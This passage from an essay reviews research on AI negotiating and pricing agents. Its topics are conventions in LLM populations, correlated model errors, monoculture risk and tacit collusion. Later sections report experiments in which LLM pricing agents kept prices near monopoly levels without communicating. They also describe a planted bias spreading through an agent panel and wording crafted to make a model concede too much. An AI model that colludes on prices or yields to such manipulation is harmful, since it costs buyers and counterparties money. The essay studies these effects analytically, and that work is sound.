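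The tag could be the name of an agent's base model. A convention such as "agents on model A get 70 from agents on model B" would be unfair, but it would prevent clashes in mixed pairs by settling which claim each side makes. Two agents on model B would have no such cue. In the fourth society, if light agents fail to agree with one another a third of the time and nobody else ever fails, the market loses about 8 per cent of its deals, all of them between copies. A different history could produce the opposite pattern, in which copies agree with one another and agents on different models clash. Learning can therefore make either same-model or mixed pairs more likely to fail, partly by chance.

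Unlike the tags in the simulation, model names correspond to differences in how much the models tend to claim. The first encounters between two models would therefore not be random, and a convention would probably grow out of each model's usual claims. A name could also become a poor guide to a model's demands when a vendor releases a new generation that claims different shares.

Firms can also change their model. Suppose agents on model A get 70 points from agents on model B, while agents on the same model get 50 from each other. A firm on B then gains 20 points against either kind of opponent by switching to A. Every firm that can switch will, and the market becomes a monoculture. Finally, agents can only learn such a convention if they know what kind of opponent they face. Most of the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed don't disclose that they are AI, so many agents would have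 to treat all their opponents alike.

### Conventions among language models

The agents in these models follow simple formulas. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses the naming game to test whether language models can form conventions. In this game, two players try to choose the same name without talking first.

The experiments usually had 24 agents and ten letters that served as names. Two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter, gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and then saw each other's choice. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. The researchers didn't tell the agents that they belonged to a group, and rewarded them only for matching their current partner. All agents in a population ran on the same model, which was either one of three versions of Meta's Llama or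 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Each of the four kinds of population settled on one letter, and all but the oldest Llama did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing among all 26 letters agreed at a similar speed.

When agents chose between two letters, the researchers could follow how one became the convention. A Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after its first match and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after its first failure to match. Since agents kept meeting new partners, small leads grew until one letter took over.

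Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when the agents showed no preference at the start. In the two-letter test, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose Q and M about equally often. After two failures, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but an agent that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third encounter 56 per cent chose M, and its lead kept growing. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and testing a single agent would not have revealed it.

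The researchers also tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention. They let a population settle on one letter, then added agents that always played the other. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. Experiments with people had suggested about 25 per cent. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents.

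Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise a famous game from their training data and act out its known result. They also argued that convergence was trivial because agents were bound to repeat a name that had just worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that repeating a successful name can block wider agreement, because different pairs begin with different names. When they asked several models who the game was against, every model described a single opponent, so the models were apparently not recalling results about large groups. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why stubborn agents could overturn a settled convention.

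I find the reply persuasive for naming games, where no letter is the right answer. The objection is more serious for bargaining, because "split it evenly" is a famous answer. In informal tests in early 2024, the same researchers asked models about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Most of the models said they relied on the published literature. If a population of language models settled on 50 each in a demand game, it would be hard to tell whether the agents had learned this from one another or from their training data.

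### Larger groups are more predictable

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) examined how the number of agents affects which convention wins. They reduced the game to two words and recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories. This let them simulate thousands of agents without running the model each time.

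Chance often decided which of two words a small group settled on, but the larger the group, the more consistently it settled on the same one. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60 per cent of the time, groups of ten 72 per cent, groups of a hundred 98 per cent and groups of a thousand practically always. The group size at which chance stopped mattering varied from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

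In a very large group, random luck averages out and the average behaviour determines the result. If $x_k$ is the share of agents with memory $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ ends up with memory $k$ after meeting one with memory $j$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

The first term counts agents that leave memory $k$ and the second counts agents that arrive at it. In most cases the equation has either one stable consensus or two. Where there are two, the starting point decides between them, and a large group of agents with empty memories always starts from about the same point. (Large Llama populations never reached a consensus for two of the eleven word pairs.)

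Different models can settle on different conventions even if their agents start out alike. Individual agents had almost the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but populations of Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi-4 settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

Flint and colleagues' results suggest an advantage of monoculture. If two online marketplaces grow up separately and both run on one model, they will probably develop the same convention once they are large, so their agents can trade with each other smoothly. If they run on different models, each may reliably develop its own convention, and their agents will clash when the marketplaces connect. Small marketplaces could end up with different conventions even on the same model. But Flint and colleagues studied only single-model populations, so their results don't show which convention would win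 if several models learned together from the start.

### Why agreeing on a name is easier than dividing money

Only part of these findings is likely to carry over to bargaining, because players in a naming game just need to match, whereas bargainers also care which agreement they reach. Agents could plausibly learn an arbitrary cue, such as whose standard contract to use, much as they learned a letter, though one firm would still prefer the other contract. We can infer little about bargaining from the exact thresholds and speeds.

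The habits that led agents to converge on a letter could cause trouble in bargaining. After a failed match, the agents usually adopted their partner's letter. If a bargainer claims 60, meets another claim of 60 and copies it, its next deal with such an opponent fails too. Its best reply would be 40. Repeating what worked is also less useful in bargaining, because a deal doesn't show that the two sides share a convention. If one agent claims 60 and another claims 40, both succeed, but if both repeat their claims with new partners, agents that claim 60 will soon meet each other and fail, which keeps a fractious state going.

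Stubborn agents also face different odds in bargaining, because an agent loses nothing by adopting a new letter but does lose by accepting a smaller share. In the game that Axtell and colleagues used, an agent used to equal division gives way to claims of 70 only if it meets them more than 40 per cent of the time. For claims of 55, the threshold is only about 10 per cent, by the formula from Young's model. Firms that wanted to shift a convention in their favour would therefore do better to raise their claims in small steps.

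Neither naming-game study had a population of language models divide money with changing partners. The experiments in which models bargained mostly followed one pair at a time. Two agents that remember each other may clash less, as GPT-5 Mini and Qwen did in the resource game, but that doesn't establish a convention for other agents.

### Agents that start afresh with every client

Many AI negotiators may never learn a convention because they carry nothing over from one client to the next. A firm can have good reason for this, since the records of one client's deals may be confidential. Its agent then starts each negotiation afresh unless the firm gives it some history or a common rule.

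In the model with tags, an agent with no memory of a group picks a claim at random. A language model with no such memory relies on its training instead. When Flint Ashery and colleagues offered all 26 letters to agents with empty memories, the agents overwhelmingly chose A. In bargaining, the default might be an even split or the share that the language model treats as usual for a buyer. If all agents start every round without memory, each round is like the first. The disagreement rates between models then stay fixed, and the mix of models directly determines the overall rate.

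If only some agents start afresh, they have the same effect as stubborn ones, because they make the same claims whatever happened before, and agents with memories adapt to them. Suppose that 45 per cent of buyers use a model that always claims 70, while the other buyers and all the sellers start by claiming 50 but learn from experience. A seller that keeps claiming 50 earns 27.5 on average, so it lowers its claim to 30, which always succeeds. The other buyers then learn that they can also claim 70. The whole market ends up with a 70 to 30 convention, although most buyers never used the model that always claims 70.

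## What happens when most negotiators share the same mistake?

The overall disagreement rate $R$ is an average, so two markets with the same $R$ can behave very differently. In one, a few deals fail every day for unrelated reasons. In the other, nearly every deal goes through for weeks, and then half of one day's deals fail because most of the agents have the same fault. This is a correlated failure, meaning that many agents fail at once for the same reason.

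Writers usually compare model monoculture to farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every farmer has planted the same variety. A shared algorithm can also do harm without a comparable shock.

### When the best tool leaves everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from an outside vendor. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. Firms that rank candidates themselves make independent mistakes, while firms that use the vendor get the same list.

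A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose one candidate is worth 100 to either firm and the others are worth nothing. A firm's own ranking puts that candidate first 60 per cent of the time, and the vendor's ranking does so 80 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the candidate ends up far down the list.

If both firms do their own ranking, they overlook the candidate only when both make a mistake, which happens 16 per cent of the time. One of them therefore hires the candidate 84 per cent of the time, and each earns 42 on average. If both use the vendor, one of them hires the candidate 80 per cent of the time, and each earns 40. If only one uses the vendor, it earns 56 and the other earns 36.

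| Firm's ranking | Other firm uses its own | Other firm uses the vendor's |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 42 | 36 |
| The vendor's | 56 | 40 |

Each firm earns more by using the vendor's ranking, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore use it, and both earn less than they would have with their own, less accurate rankings. Because they share a ranking, if it leads the first firm to overlook a candidate, the firm that hires second will overlook them too.

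Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the firms' own rankings are, as long as two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than that list's runner-up. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors don't meet the first condition. In one of them, sharing a list makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better with its competitor's list than with an equally accurate list of its own.

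The losses they calculate are also small. In one example with three candidates, total value is about 4 per cent lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another with three firms, each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

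The payoffs have the same structure as in the earlier example of bold and modest negotiating models, where each firm's best choice left all of them worse off. Firms with bold models lost money because the models' demands clashed, whereas the hiring firms lose because they have given up a second source of information. Negotiators would lose in the same way as the hiring firms if every buyer's agent overlooked the same good supplier.

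### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Separate vendors could still provide that second opinion if their models made different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the paper looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer.

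When two models on one public leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. That leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A firm that avoids its competitors' vendor but insists on a top model may therefore find that its model's mistakes are less independent of theirs than it expects.

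Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market where each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of the gap is legitimate, because firms that judge well should agree about weak applicants.

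In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher error correlation, 0.77, for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. That comparison is loose because the human range comes from earlier literature and a surprising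 event makes all reasonable forecasters wrong in the same direction.

Agents might catch one another's mistakes if they can talk. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which one agent wrote code and four others reviewed it over five rounds. The reviews reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But in the code the reviewers approved, some types of flaw became more common from round to round, and many of these types were the same whichever model the team used. Teams that combined different models had the same problem.

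These agents worked together on a task, so the result may not carry over to negotiation, where opponents have a reason to challenge each other's reading of a contract. It does show that failures can become more alike even as their number falls.

### How much can the failure rate swing?

We can work out how much correlated failure matters for a market. Suppose that $N$ deals are up for negotiation, that each fails with probability $p$, and that the failures of any two deals have correlation $r$. Let $X_i$ be 1 if deal $i$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Each $X_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and each pair has covariance $r\,p(1-p)$. The share of deals that fail is the sum of the $X_i$ divided by $N$, and its variance adds up $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances:

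$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{N p(1-p) + N(N-1)\,r\,p(1-p)}{N^2} = p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) r\right].$$

The table gives the standard deviation of the failure rate when 5 per cent of deals fail on average.

| Correlation $r$ | 1,000 deals | 1,000,000 deals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 points | 0.02 points |
| 0.01 | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.05 | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
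| 0.2 | 9.8 points | 9.7 points |

If failures are independent, the rate stays close to 5 per cent and is even steadier in a larger market. With any correlation, the second term in the bracket doesn't shrink as $N$ grows, so the rate can swing almost as much in a market of a million deals as in one of a thousand.

Because the failure rate can't fall below zero, a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 5 per cent means long quiet periods and a few very bad days. For example, if 3 per cent of deals fail on 24 days out of 25 and 53 per cent fail on the remaining day, the average is 5 per cent and $r$ is about 0.2.

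The monoculture has fewer failures on average than a mixed population where 8 per cent of deals fail every day, independently of one another, and it does better on 24 days out of 25. But a manufacturer that needs a part by tonight and can try three suppliers is worse off in the monoculture. All three deals fail there about once in 170 attempts, nearly always on a bad day, compared with about once in 2,000 in the mixed population. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes the same problem for people who apply to several banks or employers. If the models share their errors, trying several times may help little more than trying once.

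The correlations measured between models can't simply replace $r$ in the formula, because they describe two models answering the same question, while $r$ describes two deals that may be about different things. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable tendency for one model's errors on different questions to occur together when the model drew each answer independently. The tendency appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt.

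This suggests that even in a complete monoculture, $r$ could be close to zero for unrelated deals and high for deals that share something, such as a standard clause or a prompt template. If 30 per cent of deals contain the same clause, 9 per cent of all pairs of deals share it. If the correlation is 0.5 within those pairs and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.045, which is enough for a standard deviation of almost 5 points.

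### Which shared mistakes make deals fail?

Suppose a vendor updates its model, and the new version misreads a common clause about who pays for defective parts. Before the update, every agent claims 45 of a surplus of 100, so all deals succeed. The update's effect on deals depends on how the new version misreads the clause.

An updated agent could read the clause in its own client's favour, whichever side that client is on. It would then claim 60, so its deals would fail both with other updated agents ($60+60$) and with agents on other models ($60+45$). If a share $w$ of agents uses the updated model, $1-(1-w)^2$ of the deals would fail.

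The new version could instead always read the clause in the buyer's favour, so that an updated buyer's agent claims 60 and an updated seller's agent claims 30. Two updated agents still reach a deal, because they make the same mistake and their claims are compatible. Deals fail only when an updated buyer's agent meets a seller's agent on another model, which happens in $w(1-w)$ of cases. But every seller whose agent uses the new version gives up 15 points.

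| Agents on the updated model | Deals that fail if it favours its own client | Deals that fail if it favours buyers | Deals where the seller gives away 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 96% | 16% | 80% |
| Half | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| A third | 56% | 22% | 33% |

*Illustration only. The last column applies when the update favours buyers.*

A mistake in the client's favour is therefore most disruptive in a monoculture. Diversity gives limited help, because a single faulty agent is enough to make a deal fail. It would help more if the mistake were smaller. If updated agents claimed 55, only deals between two of them would fail, which would be a quarter of deals when half the agents use the model.

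If negotiators in a monoculture all misread a clause in the buyer's favour, no deals fail, so nobody gets a warning. The sellers all lose money until somebody rereads the contracts. In a mixed population, clashes would show straight away that two models read the clause differently. A low disagreement rate can therefore hide a correlated failure, and some of the clashes that diversity causes are useful.

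Someone may also exploit a shared weakness deliberately. Suppose a firm finds wording that makes a certain model concede too much or treat an old offer as binding. Vendors sell the same version to many customers, so the firm can test the wording on its own copy and then use it against every counterpart that runs on the model. Ganesh and colleagues similarly warn that attackers could exploit identical flaws in unrelated programs. In their hiring experiments, they instructed one agent in a panel to be biased for two rounds. Its bias spread to the other agents and persisted after the researchers removed the instruction.

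Buying from several vendors protects a market only if the vendors' models fail on different cases. Cohen and colleagues distinguish two reasons why models trained on one dataset might all fail on the same case. If the failure comes from chance in training, retraining with fresh randomness can produce a model that gets the case right. If the dataset lacks the information needed for that case, retraining helps little, and only more independent data will reliably fix the problem. A rare type of clause that is missing from the text all vendors train on could cause this second kind of failure.

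### Do markets correct a shared mistake?

Copies of a model don't always do the same thing at the same time. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors play a game about a mutual fund. Each investor either withdraws its money early or stays, and staying becomes less attractive as more of the others withdraw. If the fund's investments are weak, everyone should withdraw, and if they are strong, everyone should stay. In between, there is one equilibrium in which everyone withdraws and another in which nobody does.

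The study compared language models with Q-learners, simple programs that keep a score for each action and update it by trial and error. Both kinds of investor behaved as theory predicts when the investments were clearly weak or strong. In the middle range, the Q-learners converged on one sharp cut-off for withdrawing. The language models had identical prompts but formed different beliefs about what other investors would do, so some withdrew and some stayed.

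The Q-learners' uniformity became a problem when the researchers added a risk that the investment would default. The programs then often withdrew when staying was the better choice. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which an investor that suffers a rare loss after staying avoids staying again and so seldom learns that it usually pays. The language models reasoned about average returns and were largely unaffected. They also became more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the investments.

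A shared base model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared mistake. The Q-learners had no base model, but they made the same mistake because they learned in the same way from the same kind of loss. Negotiating agents that adjust to their own failed deals could all become too timid for the same reason, though the study didn't test bargaining.

When agents all make the same choice, the market may push them toward different ones. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI shippers chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Each shipper ranked three carriers, and its load went to the first one with room. Carriers raised their prices when they had to turn loads away and lowered them when they had spare capacity.

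On the first day, up to 76 per cent of requests went to one carrier. Given the same set of carriers, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the same one most often. That carrier then filled up and became expensive. In one run, its price reached the maximum allowed within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 per cent. When prices adjusted more slowly, its share took longer to fall but ended at about the same level, because full carriers still rejected loads.

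The correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved the shippers' surplus. It was also incomplete, because the three most popular carriers still received about 42 per cent of first choices at the end, compared with the 18 per cent they would have received if shippers had chosen at random.

Dividing the shippers among the three vendors had no clearly detectable effect, though five runs are too few to rule out a modest one. Telling shippers how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by about a third and doubled the shippers' surplus. When models tend to choose the same option, information about what others have done can help more than a change of vendor.

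Shared mistakes are harder to correct in bargaining than in the freight market. When a carrier is crowded, every shipper can see it in the price, but a firm whose deal fails sees only that failure. It can't tell whether its counterpart was unusually greedy or whether thousands of other agents have made the same demand. Agents with memories can lower their claims after several failures, while agents that start afresh with every client will repeat the mistake until someone changes the model or the prompt. Even in the freight market, concentration took about a week to settle, so a fault that lasts one day would do its damage before a similar adjustment could happen.

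### Is monoculture as bad as its critics think?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that it usually isn't. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on hiring, and most of their examples also come from hiring. They reject two common objections and partly accept a third.

They first discuss the objection that people whom the shared algorithm rates poorly will be rejected everywhere. They reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Different people may lose out, but there is no general reason to expect the result to be worse for any particular social group.

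This reply doesn't carry over well to bargaining, because the number of successful deals isn't fixed. A rejected candidate's job goes to somebody else, but when two agents make incompatible demands, the surplus from their deal is lost. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their reply fails if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because the number of jobs then varies. Their reply does apply when a supplier can serve only one customer and, after a failed negotiation, sells to another buyer whose agent doesn't have the same fault.

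Some people also worry that a single algorithm limits applicants' agency by leaving them no way to improve their chances, while others worry that it is too easy to game. Hedden and Raghavan think agency gives reasons both for and against a single algorithm. Where firms use many algorithms, an applicant can still pick one and learn to game it.

That is a good answer for hiring, because an applicant needs only one job and gains little from being able to fool ninety firms. But if a negotiator finds wording that works on a model, it can reuse that wording in every contract it negotiates with that model, so its gain grows with the model's share of the market.

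They take the objection about information more seriously. Many independent algorithms together have more information than one does, and they also try more options. In their simulations, a market with one algorithm was more likely to misjudge which of two options was better, because everyone abandoned the better one after a run of bad luck. Their main reply is that a monoculture can use an ensemble, which combines many algorithms into one. When they simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired slightly better people than firms with separate algorithms, and both did better than firms that shared an ordinary algorithm. They admit that building an ensemble may not be feasible.

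An ensemble of models could help negotiators read a contract more accurately, but the gain isn't guaranteed when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority vote did worse than the best single model. An ensemble also wouldn't help two agents decide which of them should give way. If both sides use the same ensemble, they are still copies, and their demands can clash for the same reasons as before.

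None of these objections is about many agents failing at once. Hedden and Raghavan mention the comparison with crop failure, but only to say that an analogy isn't enough to condemn monoculture. Their closest reply to that problem is that market forces will lead a firm to look for an independent source of information if it gains from having one. They cite a result that when firms can choose their own tools, the outcome is always at least half as good as the best possible one.

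Market forces should work reasonably well against frequent clashes. A firm whose agent often fails against copies of itself has a reason to switch, as GPT-5 Mini's users would in the resource game. Market forces work less well against rare bad days. In the example with one bad day in 25, a firm that compared failure rates on any other day would prefer the shared model, because its rate would be 3 per cent rather than 8. A firm that paid for a less common model would also bear the whole cost, while its trading partners would get part of the benefit, because they would still have someone to deal with on the day the shared model failed.

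## When does easy agreement between similar agents become collusion?

Suppose two suppliers can make the manufacturer's component at the same cost, and all three firms use agents built on one base model. If the suppliers compete, they undercut each other until the manufacturer keeps nearly all of the 100 surplus. But if the shared model has learned that a buyer and a seller should split a surplus evenly, both suppliers' agents ask for 50 and the manufacturer's agent offers 50. Their demands are compatible, but the manufacturer gets about 50 less than it would have if the suppliers had competed.

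The agents anticipate what another agent will do and choose a price that fits, whoever they are dealing with. This spares both clients a failed deal when the agents represent a buyer and a seller, but it can produce a common high price at the buyer's expense when they represent two sellers.

Once a buyer and seller have settled on a division, it holds by itself because neither gains by changing its claim alone. When two sellers charge the same high price, though, either could gain by charging slightly less and taking the other's customers. They need a reason to hold back, and usually it is that they expect a price cut today to make their rivals cut prices tomorrow. Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices in this way above the competitive level (the Nash equilibrium of a single round), without any agreement or message.

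Boldness also works differently among sellers. In the demand game, the best reply to a bolder counterpart is a lower claim, so two copies that both like to ask for a lot will make incompatible demands. Among sellers, the best reply to a rival's higher price is usually a higher price, so the same two copies would support each other's high prices.

Economists measure the result with the collusion index

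$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ is the profit at competitive prices and $\pi^M$ is the profit if one monopolist set every price. The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. If these profits are 8 and 20, firms that earn 14 have an index of 0.5. The index can also fall below 0 when sellers charge so much that customers leave, so a low value doesn't guarantee low prices.

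Research on collusion between language models largely builds on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The researchers told the agents to seek long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a program, yet prices quickly settled above the competitive level. The agents' plans rarely mentioned a price war, but 221 of the 239 sentences that did leaned towards avoiding one. When the researchers planted such a sentence in an agent's plans, the agent set higher prices than it otherwise would have. A repeat with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 produced profits equivalent to an index of about 0.43.

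### Four models in one market

In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, both firms used the same model and prompt. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied firms that use models from different vendors. He tested the cheapest model from each of four vendors, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or down to the minimum: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek's Flash model.

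Four firms sold similar products that cost 1.00 to make. In each round, each firm's agent set a price, then saw all four prices and its own sales and profit. It could also look back over the previous 20 rounds and read two short notes it had written to itself. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. If three firms charged 2.05, the fourth could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50, which would cut each rival's profit to 0.08. By Lee's demand formula, the fourth firm's most profitable price would be about 1.61. Because that is well above 1.33, one firm's high price gives the others a reason to charge more.

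Lee tested eleven compositions of this market: four with a single model, six with two firms on each of two models, and one with all four models. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and he measured the last 50 rounds of each run.

| Market | Collusion index | Average index of these models' own markets | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 |
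| Gemini | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

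*A run settled if at most five of its last 50 rounds contained a price change of more than 0.005.*

In their own market, Claude firms captured 79 per cent of the monopoly rent, which is the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Gemini firms captured 72 per cent in theirs, DeepSeek firms 24 per cent and GPT firms none. But the GPT firms weren't competing. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level, so the firms earned little and buyers paid more than a cartel would have charged. The agents' notes contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices, and prices followed whichever firm had moved last. This result comes from one small model and shouldn't be generalised to all GPT models, because GPT-5.2 did collude in the test by Fish and colleagues.

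Mixing models didn't reliably lower collusion. The average collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model markets, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Pairing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek gave a higher index than those models' same-model markets would suggest, while pairing Claude with DeepSeek or GPT gave a lower one. Only the fully mixed market was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market.

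The statistical evidence for these patterns is fragile. Lee made seven such comparisons, and none passes his main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The drop in the fully mixed market narrowly passes a second test and was almost equally large in both batches of runs. The small effect for Gemini and GPT changed sign between batches.

The models' pricing habits may explain why the mix matters. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, regardless of their rivals. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped. After that, Gemini agents that were undercut lowered their price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents only 18 per cent. Prices therefore stayed roughly where the early fall had ended, and Gemini's high opening price made that level higher. In the fully mixed market, the one Gemini firm faced three rivals that started lower,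 and half the runs ended near the competitive price. Buyers in that market kept about 94 per cent of what they would have gained from competitive instead of monopoly prices.

A habit can also keep a market at a price that benefits nobody. In four of the Gemini-only runs, the price stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half its competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable, cooperative outcome.

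### The firm that raises the price earns less

When two models shared a market, DeepSeek consistently earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini raised the market's prices but earned the least of the three collusive models. In the market it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini firms charged 1.85 and DeepSeek firms charged 1.79. Because of that six-cent difference, DeepSeek firms had a profit index of 0.87 and Gemini firms had 0.59.

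Economists had predicted this pattern in theories of price leadership, where one firm keeps the price high and its followers sell more by charging slightly less. The followers' advantage lasts only if the leader doesn't retaliate, and Gemini rarely did.

These profits give firms a reason to choose different models. When all four firms use Gemini, their average index is 0.72. If two of them switched to DeepSeek, those two would average 0.87. When all four use DeepSeek, the average is 0.24, and two firms that switched to Gemini would average 0.59. Firms choosing in pairs would thus leave either monoculture for the mixed market, which has an average index of 0.73 and is about as collusive as the Gemini monoculture. Lee only tested even splits, so we don't know what one firm would gain by switching alone.

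### Which differences between sellers lower prices?

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) also compared same-model and mixed markets. It built on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which language-model agents divided up a market without communicating. Two firms each decide how much of two products to make, and they collude when each leaves one product largely to the other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the division went beyond the ordinary equilibrium.

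Same-model pairs scored 2.80 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.93 with GPT-5 Mini and 3.20 with Grok-4 Fast. The three mixed pairs scored 2.93, 3.13 and 3.60. Each score averages only 15 runs, and the researchers found no evidence that mixing vendors reliably disrupts collusion or that copies collude more. To divide products, the firms must make different choices, and copies were worse at this than different models in the naming experiments. In the experiment that this one builds on, each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival. Even two copies can use such a cost difference to work out who should take which product.

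Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied what sellers want and what they can see. They start from a condition for collusion to last. A seller that keeps to the high price earns $\pi_C$ in every round. If it undercuts its rival, it earns a larger profit $\pi_D$ once. If the rival notices, both sellers charge the competitive price from then on and earn $\pi_N$. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the rival notices, and let $\delta$ be the weight the seller gives to profit in the next round compared with profit now. Keeping to the high price pays if

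$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_D - \pi_C}{(\pi_D - \pi_C) + \rho\,(\pi_C - \pi_N)}.$$

With the profits from Lee's market (0.34, 0.20 and 0.08), a seller needs a $\delta$ of at least 0.54 to hold the price if its rival always notices a price cut. If the rival notices only a quarter of the time, the minimum rises to 0.82. If the rival never notices, a seller that values today's profit even slightly more than tomorrow's would not hold the price. The arrangement fails if either seller's $\delta$ is below its minimum.

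Keppo and colleagues then ran experiments with an open-weight model derived from DeepSeek-R1. In the prompt, they set $\delta$ to 0.95 to make sellers patient or 0 to make them impatient, and they ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two impatient sellers | about 0% |
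| One with full data, one that can't see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient sellers, one on a 32B model and one on a 14B model | 21% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learner | 2% or 8% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

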